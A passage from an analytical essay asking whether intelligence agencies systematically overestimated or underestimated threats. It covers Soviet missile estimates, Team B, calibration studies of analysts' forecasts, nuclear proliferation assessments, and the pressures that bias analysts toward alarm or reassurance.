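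Halperin and Stone's other objection was better. They argued that officials had overestimated how soon Soviet missiles would become accurate and carry several warheads aimed at different targets, and the danger from a missile force depends on these qualities as well as on numbers. Officials had also expected too much of Soviet missile defences. In 1967 McNamara told Congress that the United States had to plan for such defences around major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, but the Soviets never extended theirs beyond Moscow. McNamara was giving a planning assumption, not a middle estimate, so this example is weaker evidence of overestimation than Halperin and Stone suggest.

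Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was more sympathetic to Wohlstetter, gave a more striking example. He recalled that American forecasters had at one time expected the Soviets to have about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By the mid-1970s they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and apparently no short-range ones. Nitze thought the early forecasts had been reasonable, but that the United States responded to them by putting more warheads on its missiles, and the Soviets then dropped a defence that could no longer work. If he was right, the forecasts proved wrong partly because the United States acted on them, much as a warning can prevent an attack.

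Wohlstetter's numbers therefore refute the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. But he counted only missiles and bombers, so his numbers don't show whether officials overestimated the Soviet threat as a whole.

### Aspin's mixed record

By 1980 the popular accusation had reversed, and critics said the agencies had chronically underestimated the Soviet build-up. Aspin (1980), in *Debate Over U.S. Strategy a Mixed Record*, examined forecasts of eight major Soviet weapons developments, from the first atomic bomb to the missile improvements of the 1970s. He found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts that were about right. He blamed most of the errors on ordinary human failings in judging the intelligence, and few on how it was collected.

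Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House intelligence committee, was hardly a natural defender of the Pentagon. In 1974 he had said on television that its real competition was between the Army and the Navy, never with the Soviet Union. His sample is broad, covering three decades and several kinds of judgment, including dates and technical quality. But it has only eight cases, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out, so his survey can show that errors went both ways, but not how often.

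Aspin opened with two incompatible quotations. Daniel Graham, a retired general, said that the entire intelligence community had underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force for a decade after the missile gap. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, said that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated "worst case". Graham was much closer to the truth about the number of Soviet missiles and bombers in the 1960s, but Kistiakowsky had a stronger case on the missile gap and on missile defences.

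### Team B

The best-known charge of underestimation came from Team B, a group of outside experts whom the director of central intelligence appointed in 1976 to challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) concluded that estimates up to 1975 had tended "consistently to underestimate" the intensity, scope and threat of Soviet programmes. It mainly blamed mirror-imaging, arguing that Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too, when those leaders were preparing to fight and win one. It warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

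Team B had a point about the 1960s, when officials wrongly assumed that the Soviets shared an American idea of how many missiles were enough. Its own judgments are harder to check, because its report on Soviet aims did not forecast weapon numbers. But the exercise also covered the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet documents have since made it possible to check those estimates.

Accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land very close to an underground silo to destroy the missile inside. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads will fall, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official, to compare the American estimates with Soviet data.

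| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | US estimate after Team B | Soviet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type with separately aimed warheads | 470 m at best | About 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The estimates that Team B thought too complacent already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and after 1976 the agencies overstated it further. Podvig notes that the first revision was small by itself. It did more harm when the agencies also mistook the improved missiles of the late 1970s for a more advanced generation they had not expected until the 1980s. The Soviets did not deploy missiles with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988.

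These errors greatly affected the estimated balance of power. A 1981 National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's silo-based missiles by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that they barely had that ability in 1991. So the peak of danger that Team B thought possible in the early 1980s did not come, at least in the form of a Soviet force able to wipe out America's land-based missiles.

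Some projections of warhead numbers were also too high. The highest was 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the missiles that Podvig lists for 1985 could carry about 6,500.

His evidence on Soviet aims also counts against Team B, though less decisively. Around 1970 Soviet leaders chose to put their new missiles in stronger silos so that enough would survive an American attack to strike back. Senior officers later denied that they had sought the ability to win by striking first. They had reasons to deny this even if it was true, and the missiles' inaccuracy does not prove that Soviet aims were modest. But Team B had treated the scale of the build-up as strong evidence of a plan for victory, and a wish to survive an attack would explain much of it equally well.

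### Did the errors follow a pattern?

Halperin and Stone suggested that Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could make a technical breakthrough, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce the result, and finally surprised by how long production went on. This pattern fits the forecast that dated the Soviet atomic bomb too late, the missile gap and the low forecasts of the 1960s well. It fits the 1970s badly, because analysts then expected a technical improvement in accuracy too early.

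Alternatively, each embarrassing error may have pushed the next forecasts in the opposite direction. Wohlstetter thought that Sputnik pushed forecasts up in 1957, because the agencies had underestimated how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM, and that the overestimated missile gap pushed them down in the 1960s. Team B's attack on those low forecasts then helped produce the exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and new evidence also contributed each time. Still, this pattern explains more of the record than a constant bias in either direction.

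It also fits Wohlstetter's own conclusion, which was milder than those others drew from his figures: "Our officials sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right." He added in 1974 that it would be unfortunate to swing from understatement to the opposite extreme. Within a few years, the agencies had made that swing in their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy.

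## What do large sets of intelligence forecasts show?

All 51 of Albert Wohlstetter's predictions were about the Soviet Union. Researchers have since scored larger and more varied collections, which come closer to a fair test than either his tally or the famous surprises. Their results seem to conflict. Canadian analysts were accurate but slightly underconfident, while officials who answered a survey were far too confident. On nuclear proliferation, one scholar finds that American agencies usually expected too many new nuclear states, and another finds that agencies usually underestimated countries' nuclear progress.

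### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials. In the internal version of each report, they gave their forecasts one of nine probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened, and they agreed on 90 per cent of 50 forecasts that both judged.

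The Canadian analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94 per cent of cases. The published figures imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The analysts also did well on the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, while the analysts scored 0.074.

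Their average forecast also came within one percentage point of the base rate, the share of predicted events that happened. This does not prove that they leaned toward neither alarm nor reassurance, because nobody sorted the forecasts by whether the event was a danger. Some concerned wars, and others were that something would not happen. One, for example, put the odds at 9 in 10 that distrust would stop a country and an armed or political group from forming a stronger alliance. An analyst who rated every war too likely and every peace too unlikely could still have a perfect average, since the two errors would cancel. The Canadian result is therefore evidence that the analysts did not overestimate the likelihood of events in general, but they may still have overestimated the likelihood of harmful ones.

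The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts' calibration by making them more extreme, turning 75 per cent into 90, for instance, and 25 per cent into 10. This cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to under 5. When forecasting threats, underconfident analysts are too reassuring about the likely ones and too alarmist about the unlikely ones. The underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

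The Canadian analysts' high score did not come only from easy questions, a problem the CIA's Abbot Smith warned about in his own agency's estimates. Raters graded the Canadian forecasts by difficulty, and the analysts did well on both the easier and the harder ones. If we take one event that happened and one that did not, the chance that the analysts had given the first a higher probability was about 97 per cent for easier forecasts and 91 per cent for harder ones.

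Vagueness is a more serious problem. The main analysis left out about a third of the reports' 2,315 unconditional forecasts, mostly because analysts had written "could" or "might" or had described the event too loosely to tell whether it occurred. When Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts without numbers and treated each as a 50 per cent estimate, the Brier score was still only 0.097. The larger doubt is whether other agencies would do as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so a division that put numbers on its forecasts for six years was unusual.

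### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and nearly three-quarters were serving officers. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

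The officials were badly overconfident. Among the answers given as percentages, which were most of them, statements rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

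Overconfidence is different from a bias toward alarm, and could easily make warning agencies complacent about the unlikely but ruinous attacks they worry about most. In the numerical answers, statements that officials gave a 10 per cent chance of being true turned out true 32 per cent of the time. A commander who was similarly overconfident, and ignored every danger that seemed only 10 per cent likely, would be ignoring some with a chance of nearly one in three.

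The officials' errors were larger, though, when they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true (33 percentage points) than when they gave it a 10 per cent chance (22 points). This suggested that they were too ready to believe the statements they were shown, which Friedman calls a bias toward false positives. But the questions could have caused the difference, if the survey happened to include many plausible falsehoods.

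To check, he wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one of them at random. For example, half estimated the chances that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and half estimated the chances that Islamic State had killed more. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs on average, so their average answers should have added up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent, and they exceeded 100 on 244 of them. Officials therefore overestimated the chances by about five percentage points on average, whichever version they saw.

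Friedman thinks this bias may contribute to threat inflation, and it probably does when officials mostly ask about threats. In 2002, for instance, American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and wrongly concluded that it was. The tubes were for conventional rockets. But the experiment shows a bias toward the proposed explanation, not toward danger. An official who asks whether a neighbour will attack will tend to overestimate the chance of an attack, and one who asks whether the neighbour is only holding an exercise will tend to overestimate the chance of that. Israeli analysts accepted the exercise explanation in October 1973, shortly before Egypt attacked.

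These answers are not equivalent to finished intelligence. The officials worked alone and quickly, were told not to look anything up, and did not know the answers to most of the questions. A specialist in the region wrote each Canadian forecast, which then went to a manager and often to other experts. The Canadian analysts also largely chose what to predict, whereas the survey's designer chose the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the choice of questions could account for part of the difference between the two studies.

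Friedman presents the survey as a measure of intuition, and argues that first impressions influence even careful analysis. He adds that nobody knows whether agencies' procedures reduce the overconfidence, preserve it or make it worse. The Canadian results suggest that at least one agency's procedures replaced it with underconfidence. The survey is better evidence about colonels and diplomats, who read intelligence and often act on instinct, than about the analysts who write it. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did better, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

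### Ninety-nine American forecasts

Finished American intelligence reports have been tested on a much smaller scale. Friedman cites Stastny and Lehner's study of 99 forecasts by US analysts, which were poorly calibrated overall. The forecasts came from 41 well-regarded reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, that gave the agreed views of several agencies. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities.

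Taken at face value, the results show that American agencies expected far more events than occurred. Of the 29 events that the reports seemed to put at between 20 and 40 per cent, only one occurred. Two of the 22 between 40 and 60 per cent occurred, as did eight of the 24 between 60 and 80 per cent. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, roughly 36 of these 75 events would have occurred, rather than 11.

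However, there are good reasons to be cautious about this number. The five readers gave their own forecasts before reading each report, and these were fairly strongly correlated (0.52) with the figures they then took from the report, so some of the error may be the readers' own. The researchers also often turned a report's loose language into precise, checkable events. In their example, "widespread" violence becomes a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week. A report could be right about the violence even if that narrower event never happened. Analysts who bet on the same 99 questions in an internal prediction market also overestimated how likely the events were, though by less, which suggests that the questions were part of the problem.

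Still, in both the Canadian and American forecasts, though not in the survey, events that analysts thought fairly unlikely, at around 25 or 30 per cent, happened even less often than they predicted. If the same is true of dangers, finished intelligence somewhat overstates the probability of unlikely threats, but neither study sorted its events in a way that could prove this.

### Which countries wanted the bomb?

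Estimates of nuclear proliferation don't have this problem. American agencies nearly always regarded another nuclear-armed country as a danger, so wrongly predicting that a country would seek the bomb was an error toward alarm, and wrongly predicting that it would not was an error toward reassurance.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined nearly 200 testable judgments about foreign countries' nuclear intentions in National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 per cent were correct, but the early ones were poor. Miller's online appendix gives the percentage of predictions of each kind that were right, and the table below is based on converting those percentages back into counts. The hit rate covers judgments about countries that did seek weapons, and the false alarm rate covers judgments about all the others.

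| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, correctly | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted proliferation, wrongly | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted restraint, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted restraint, wrongly | 4 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 77% |
| False alarm rate | 72% | 8% |

In 1957 and 1958 the analysts erred toward alarm 18 times and toward reassurance four times. They expected countries to seek nuclear weapons almost regardless of whether those countries were doing so. In the 1960s they erred slightly more often toward reassurance (13 times) than toward alarm (eight times).

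The analysts' false alarm rate fell while their hit rate barely changed. If they had merely become more reluctant to predict proliferation, both rates would have fallen. Their skill as measured by d′, which is zero for guessing, rose from about 0.2 to 2.1. Their most certain forecasts also became more reliable. Of 14 statements from 1957–58 that Miller coded as giving a 100 per cent chance, six proved true, compared with 29 of 31 in the later period.

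The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the 199 judgments. Seven friendly countries, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, were each the subject of at least two of the false alarms in the 1950s, so much of the improvement came from analysts changing their minds about a few governments. The score also depends on which countries are counted as having sought weapons, and it falls to 75 per cent with another scholar's list of nuclear programmes. A further 54 judgments were too vague to test, but vague language was no more common in the later years, so the analysts did not improve their record by hedging more.

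Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Better satellite pictures are an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because the estimates improved most for the European allies and Japan, while the Corona satellites concentrated on nuclear sites in other countries. Photographs of a reactor also reveal little about whether a government wants a bomb.

### How many new nuclear states?

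Schneider, in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*, scored whole documents instead of single judgments. He examined the 12 American assessments of worldwide proliferation, dated from 1957 to 1991, that had been declassified by mid-2018. He compared the number of states each assessment forecast to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, usually within ten years, with the number that did. Eight assessments were much too high, three were slightly too low, and one had no net error, though none was right about every country.

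Schneider and Miller largely agree on the years they both cover. Like Miller, Schneider finds clear overprediction in the 1950s and better estimates in the 1960s, when all three slight underestimates appeared. Their results seem to diverge afterwards. Schneider describes the estimates from the mid-1970s onward as consistently alarmist, whereas in his appendix Miller scores a 1974 estimate as 89 per cent correct.

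Both descriptions could be true. Suppose an estimate covers 20 countries, two of which will seek nuclear weapons, and it names those two plus two others. It is right about 18 of the 20 countries, or 90 per cent, yet it predicts twice as many new nuclear programmes as there will be. Because most countries never seek nuclear weapons, an agency can be right about nearly all of them and still greatly overstate how many will. Net totals, by contrast, can hide errors about individual countries. An estimate that named three wrong countries and missed three real ones would appear to have no error.

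Schneider thinks analysts overpredicted because they inferred intention from capability. They could find out which countries had reactors and trained engineers, but they rarely had good evidence of what a government wanted. Some 40 to 50 countries could build a bomb if they chose to, about 35 have at some point taken steps toward one, and only ten have finished. Anyone who infers intention from capability will therefore expect too many nuclear states. The theory is plausible, but Schneider acknowledges that outsiders can hardly test it, since the declassified estimates usually leave out the reasoning. Some governments also had not yet decided whether they wanted a bomb, so there was sometimes no intention for analysts to discover.

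Some alarming forecasts might have been wrong because the US government acted on them and persuaded countries not to build nuclear weapons. Schneider allowed for this and says that his results did not change. He also excluded every statement that a country "could" or "might" build weapons. That is the right rule for scoring forecasts, but it misses some of the alarm a reader would have felt, because a long list of what countries could do is frightening even if analysts never predict that they will do it.

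### How fast were known programmes moving?

The studies disagree more sharply about capability, meaning how soon a country already working on a nuclear bomb will succeed, than about intention, meaning whether a country wants one. The CIA got a capability estimate of this kind wrong before the Soviet test of 1949.

Montgomery and Mount's 2014 study of American failures to predict nuclear weapons programmes looked at estimates of particular countries and, according to Schneider, found that overestimation was the norm. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, similarly reports Montgomery's view that the mistake about Iraq was part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier conference paper on the same subject, reports that American agencies overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others.

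Alexander Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website. He wrote that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. He also calculated that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time. According to the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, the wider study behind these figures compared American, British, East German and other European estimates, focusing especially on five programmes.

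The article does not list the estimates behind the ten-to-one figure or explain how he scored them. The figure may also include errors about things other than a country's progress toward the bomb. The article's example of an underestimate is the CIA's failure to foresee that the Soviet Union, already an established nuclear power, would put missiles in Cuba. The Belfer Center summary refers to underestimating "proliferation risks", which could include intentions.

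*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) presents its evidence much more openly, going through American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s one by one. Clear overestimates were a minority, and overestimates of India often came when analysts expected it to race against China or Pakistan. The agencies usually described a country's current capabilities accurately but struggled to predict what its government would do with them.

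Forecasts about India erred in both directions. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. Early in 1969, British intelligence forecast that India would still lack a nuclear capability in five years. India exploded its first nuclear device, which it called peaceful, five years and four months later, in May 1974, so the forecast was literally correct but of little use. In 1972, American analysts had estimated a roughly even chance of such a "peaceful" test in the next several years. That was a good forecast, but their attention then drifted, and they gave no warning before the test. Afterwards they overestimated how quickly India would turn its device into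 weapons.

The British judged Argentina's intentions about right but erred toward reassurance on its capability. In 1979 they reported no evidence that its government intended to start a weapons programme, which Bollfrass considers a fair conclusion. But they did not know that Argentina had begun building a secret uranium enrichment plant the year before.

Evidence from two countries cannot establish a general rule, and Bollfrass chose these two because their programmes were ambiguous. His scores also rest on careful reading rather than counts, and historians still dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. But the study does refute the idea that agencies routinely inflate proliferation threats.

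### Does the conflict disappear?

Separating intentions from progress resolves much of the apparent contradiction between alarm and reassurance. An agency can suspect too many countries of wanting the bomb and still underestimate the few that are secretly building one. Both errors could have the same cause, because civilian reactors are easy to see and make many countries look like candidates, while the facilities that matter are hidden, as the Soviet reactor was in the 1940s and Argentina's enrichment plant was in the 1970s. Critics could therefore call the same agency alarmist or complacent, depending on whether they looked at all the countries it suspected or only at those with real programmes.

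The start date also matters. A count that starts in the 1960s leaves out the two years with the worst false alarms in Miller's data, much as a tally of Soviet missiles that starts in 1962 leaves out the missile gap.

Some disagreement remains after these adjustments. Montgomery and Mount studied individual countries and still found overestimates more common, so counting too many suspects does not fully explain their result. Schneider would also expect overestimates of progress, because analysts who concentrate on equipment forget how hard it is to manage a weapons programme. In Bollfrass's own account of India, at least five American and British assessments between 1964 and 1972 exaggerated how soon it could have a bomb or an arsenal. That record is hard to reconcile with a ratio of ten to one, unless other countries were very different.

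If British and American estimates were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and ten of every eleven errors were underestimates, then fewer than one estimate in a hundred was too high. In Miller's data on intentions, about five in a hundred were too high even in the good years of the 1960s. The two men measured different things, but a gap this large also casts doubt on whether the ten-to-one ratio describes proliferation estimates in general.

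The evidence that American agencies expected too many nuclear states, in the 1950s and again from the mid-1970s, is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were usually late on known programmes. The second claim may well be right, since the Soviet bomb fits it and Bollfrass adds Pakistan and North Korea. But establishing it would require a published list that compares dated estimates with when each programme reached the stage in question.

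Even then, the scorer would have to make difficult choices. In July 1965 British intelligence judged that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so. Bollfrass treats this as an overstatement. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in May 1974, about one and a half to two and a half years later, depending on the month work began. By that measure the estimate was only a little too short, or possibly right, though India had less to work with in 1965. But if the scorer counts only weapons that an aircraft can deliver, India probably had none until around 1990, and the estimate was far too alarmist.

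## What pushes agencies toward alarm, and what pushes them toward reassurance?

The same agencies could suspect too many countries of wanting the bomb and still be slow to notice real progress toward it, so calling some agencies nervous and others complacent does not fully explain their errors. Analysts work under several pressures at once, and the balance between them changes with the question and the circumstances.

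### Worst cases as insurance

Garthoff describes a pressure toward alarm that many analysts saw as prudence. During the Cold War, nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. The choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging toward the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

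This is a sound rule for planners when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. It goes wrong when several people apply it in turn, even if each is honest and could defend what he did. In the earlier example, an enemy might have anywhere from 100 to 200 bombers, and the right planning figure is 175. If analysts add the margin themselves and report 175, and planners mistake that for a middle estimate and add another 25, the government prepares for 200, the top of the range.

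Between 1946 and 1952, for example, estimates of the Soviet ability to attack the West usually described a worst case 18 months to two years away, and that interval did not shrink as the years passed. The estimates did not include the likelihood of war.

Garthoff also doubts that overestimating the threat as insurance did little harm. Analysts almost never considered that the Soviets might be reacting to American forces. If an overestimate led the United States to build more weapons, the Soviets might build more in reply, and the threat would grow to match the estimate. False alarms can also be dangerous in a crisis. Jervis (1988) points out that leaders who come to see war as inevitable may decide that striking first is the only way to limit the damage.

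### Who gains from a larger threat?

In the 1950s the American army, navy and air force each had the main responsibility for intelligence in its own field, so each could have exaggerated the enemy forces that justified its budget. The overestimates of Soviet heavy bombers, missiles, submarines and aircraft carriers fit this suspicion. But the early figures for Soviet ground forces were much too low, even though the American army had good reason to want high ones. Budgets seem to explain the quarrels between the services better than they explain the services' errors. In the dispute over the missile gap, for example, the army and navy had reason to resist forecasts that could have won the air force money at their expense.

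Fear of blame affects civilian analysts too. In April 1950 the CIA's estimates office, ORE, judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack, a judgment Garthoff calls sensible. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and two months later the CIA dropped the judgment under pressure. The dissenters may simply have been more worried, but analysts who are alone in giving reassurance take all the blame if they are wrong, and ORE had already been badly wrong about the Soviet bomb.

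Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, notes that critics attack analysts for false alarms as well as misses, but the penalties are probably unequal. In an essay reprinted in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, Davis observes that the public hears little about failures to foresee good news, such as the collapse of the East German government.

Political leaders have a more obvious motive than agencies to exaggerate when they want support for a policy, and most of the literature on threat inflation is about them. Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that the White House could oversell the Iraqi threat partly because it controlled which intelligence the public saw. The public version of the October 2002 intelligence estimate supports his argument, since it dropped many of the secret version's caveats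 and played down the dissents. But the secret version was badly wrong too, and the main American inquiries found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments.

Leaders who keep asking about the same danger may also influence analysts without pressing them, since the officials in Friedman's survey tended to overrate whatever possibility he asked them about.

Psychologists have also found that people generally give more weight to bad news than to good. Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue in *Bad World* (2019) that this negativity bias makes leaders see too many threats. The bias is well established in individuals, but nobody has shown how much of it survives in an agency's finished reports. Johnson's earlier book was about how overconfidence leads states into war. When analysts compare an enemy's strength with their own side's, the two biases would pull the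 estimate in opposite directions.

### Betting that nothing will change

Experts usually forecast well by expecting events to go on as before. This habit fails when something new happens, and it can fail worst among the people who know the most, which Davis calls the "paradox of expertise". In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran, who had studied the country for more than twenty years and spoke Farsi, judged that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The shah lost power five months later. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were telling President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to come down soon when an aide urged him to turn on the television. One analyst who had also been wrong recalled "a nearly perfect correlation" between his colleagues' expertise and how long they took to see what was happening in Eastern Europe.

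When analysts wrongly assume that things will stay the same, they err toward reassurance if the existing situation is peaceful, and toward alarm if a government already has a record of hostility or secret weapons. In 2002 they assumed that Iraq was still doing what it had done before 1991. The fall of the Berlin Wall was good news for the United States, so failing to expect it was also an error toward alarm.

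Twelve years earlier, a different assumption about Iraq had led to too much reassurance. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Davis reports that so many analysts shared this belief that they rarely examined it and did not explicitly recognise how heavily their forecast depended on it. Israel had relied on its conception of Egyptian strategy in much the same way before October 1973.

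Mirror-imaging leads more consistently to reassurance, at least about attacks. As Grabo explains, analysts who would not start a war themselves tend to regard one as irrational and therefore unlikely. In the summer of 1968, more than 25,000 Warsaw Pact troops came to Czechoslovakia for manoeuvres. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes joint assessments for ministers, concluded that Soviet intervention could not be "altogether excluded" but was unlikely. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* calls this a classic case of mirror-imaging. The British thought sending in tanks would be counterproductive, but Moscow sent them in that August.

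Willard Matthias, who sat on the board that drafted American National Intelligence Estimates, found the same fault in his own work. In April 1967 he presided over an estimate that Israel and its Arab neighbours were unlikely to try to settle their dispute by force, partly because the great powers would probably restrain them. War broke out in June, after the Soviets had helped set off the crisis by passing Syria and Egypt intelligence about Israeli plans for a raid. In *Making Estimative Judgments*, Matthias (1967) admits that the board had overestimated "Soviet good sense", as it had before the Cuban missile crisis.

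Americans also found it hard to imagine that the Soviets might be afraid of them. In 1983, American analysts largely discounted signs that Soviet leaders feared a Western nuclear attack. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, a later official review found the analysts' estimates overconfident and too optimistic, because the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, but American analysts probably found the fear harder to take seriously because they knew their own government was not planning an attack.

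### Two reviews of failure

Two official reviews in the early 1980s reached similar conclusions about the causes of surprise. In the United States, the CIA's Senior Review Panel examined estimates that preceded major failures since 1945. *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting* (1984), by Willis Armstrong and his colleagues on the panel, reports that analysts had tended to pick the one outcome they thought most likely and to rely on precedent when something fundamental was changing. The CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), a collection of papers on a new course for analysts whose students the panel briefed, says that most of the agency's failures had concerned military threats, revolutions in the Third World and sharp changes of policy, all of which are breaks with the past.

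In Britain, the former codebreaker Douglas Nicoll reviewed how well the JIC had warned of foreign aggression, including the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He blamed mirror-imaging and the related habits of assuming that foreign leaders would assess a situation as British analysts did (which he called transferred judgement) and holding on to an early view as contrary evidence came in (perseveration). He finished shortly before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The JIC had made much the same kind of mistake again, expecting Argentina to increase the pressure gradually and use force only as a last resort.

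Both reviews explain how misses happen, but neither shows how often analysts lean toward reassurance, because both concentrated on failures. *Dateline Langley* counts at least 30 alleged American intelligence failures since 1960 that Congress or the press had investigated, and adds that nobody outside government knew the number of successes, so no one could calculate a track record. Mirror-imaging and assuming continuity must also have produced many correct forecasts, since most governments do not attack their neighbours in most years.

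### Fear of crying wolf, and the need for calm

Analysts who suspect an attack have a reason to wait, because each false alarm makes the next warning less convincing. A supervisor of the CIA analysts who followed the Arab and Israeli armies in 1973 later told Davis that his team had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When they saw it, they decided to wait for a second, and then for a third so as not to get ahead of the Israelis. By the time the third sign appeared, the war had begun.

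An enemy's delay can have a similar effect. Grabo writes that in Korea in 1950, Chinese forces came in late and then put off their counteroffensive as American troops advanced toward the Chinese border, which encouraged a false belief that they would not attack at all. Agencies probably fear crying wolf most when the enemy has prepared slowly or changed his plans, since their first warnings will then have come too early.

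The expense and inconvenience of precautions affect leaders more directly than analysts. Davis notes that officials dislike costly, unpopular or inconvenient measures, especially against a danger they have not yet thought much about. They also have limited money, troops and time, and may need them for another threat. This gives them a reason to demand stronger evidence before they act. It is less clear that these burdens make analysts judge an attack less likely. The best evidence for that would be an agency whose estimates became less alarming whenever mobilisation became more expensive, and nobody seems to have looked for one.

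Leaders who have staked their reputations on a policy can affect analysts more directly, as happened with an American estimate on South Vietnam. Matthias and his staff began the estimate in October 1962, and wrote in their draft that the struggle would "at best" be long and costly and that the South Vietnamese alone could not prevent their eventual destruction. His board removed the gloomiest passages and put more of the blame on President Ngo Dinh Diem. The State Department's representative objected, no doubt because American policy was to work with Diem. John McCone, the CIA's director, was also uneasy because officials back from Vietnam were more hopeful, and he told the board to consult four of them.

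Matthias thought none of the four tried to mislead anyone, but each was committed to the existing policy. They disputed particular facts as "too pessimistic" without offering a clear argument against the whole. Matthias was tired of the controversy and had a deadline, so he softened the text further. The version approved in April 1963 said that the Communist advance had been "blunted" and the situation was improving. Diem fell about six months later, and by the end of 1964 South Vietnam was in a critical state. McCone later told Matthias that the analysts had been "right the first time".

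The case supports Matthias's conclusion that analysts should not ask the people carrying out a policy whether its premises are sound. But the board had begun to weaken the draft before any policymakers saw it, so the case doesn't show that policymakers alone caused the error. The military representatives at the first meeting also had a stake in the war, yet they liked the gloomy draft, partly because it blamed military failures on politics.

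### Do agencies swing from one error to the other?

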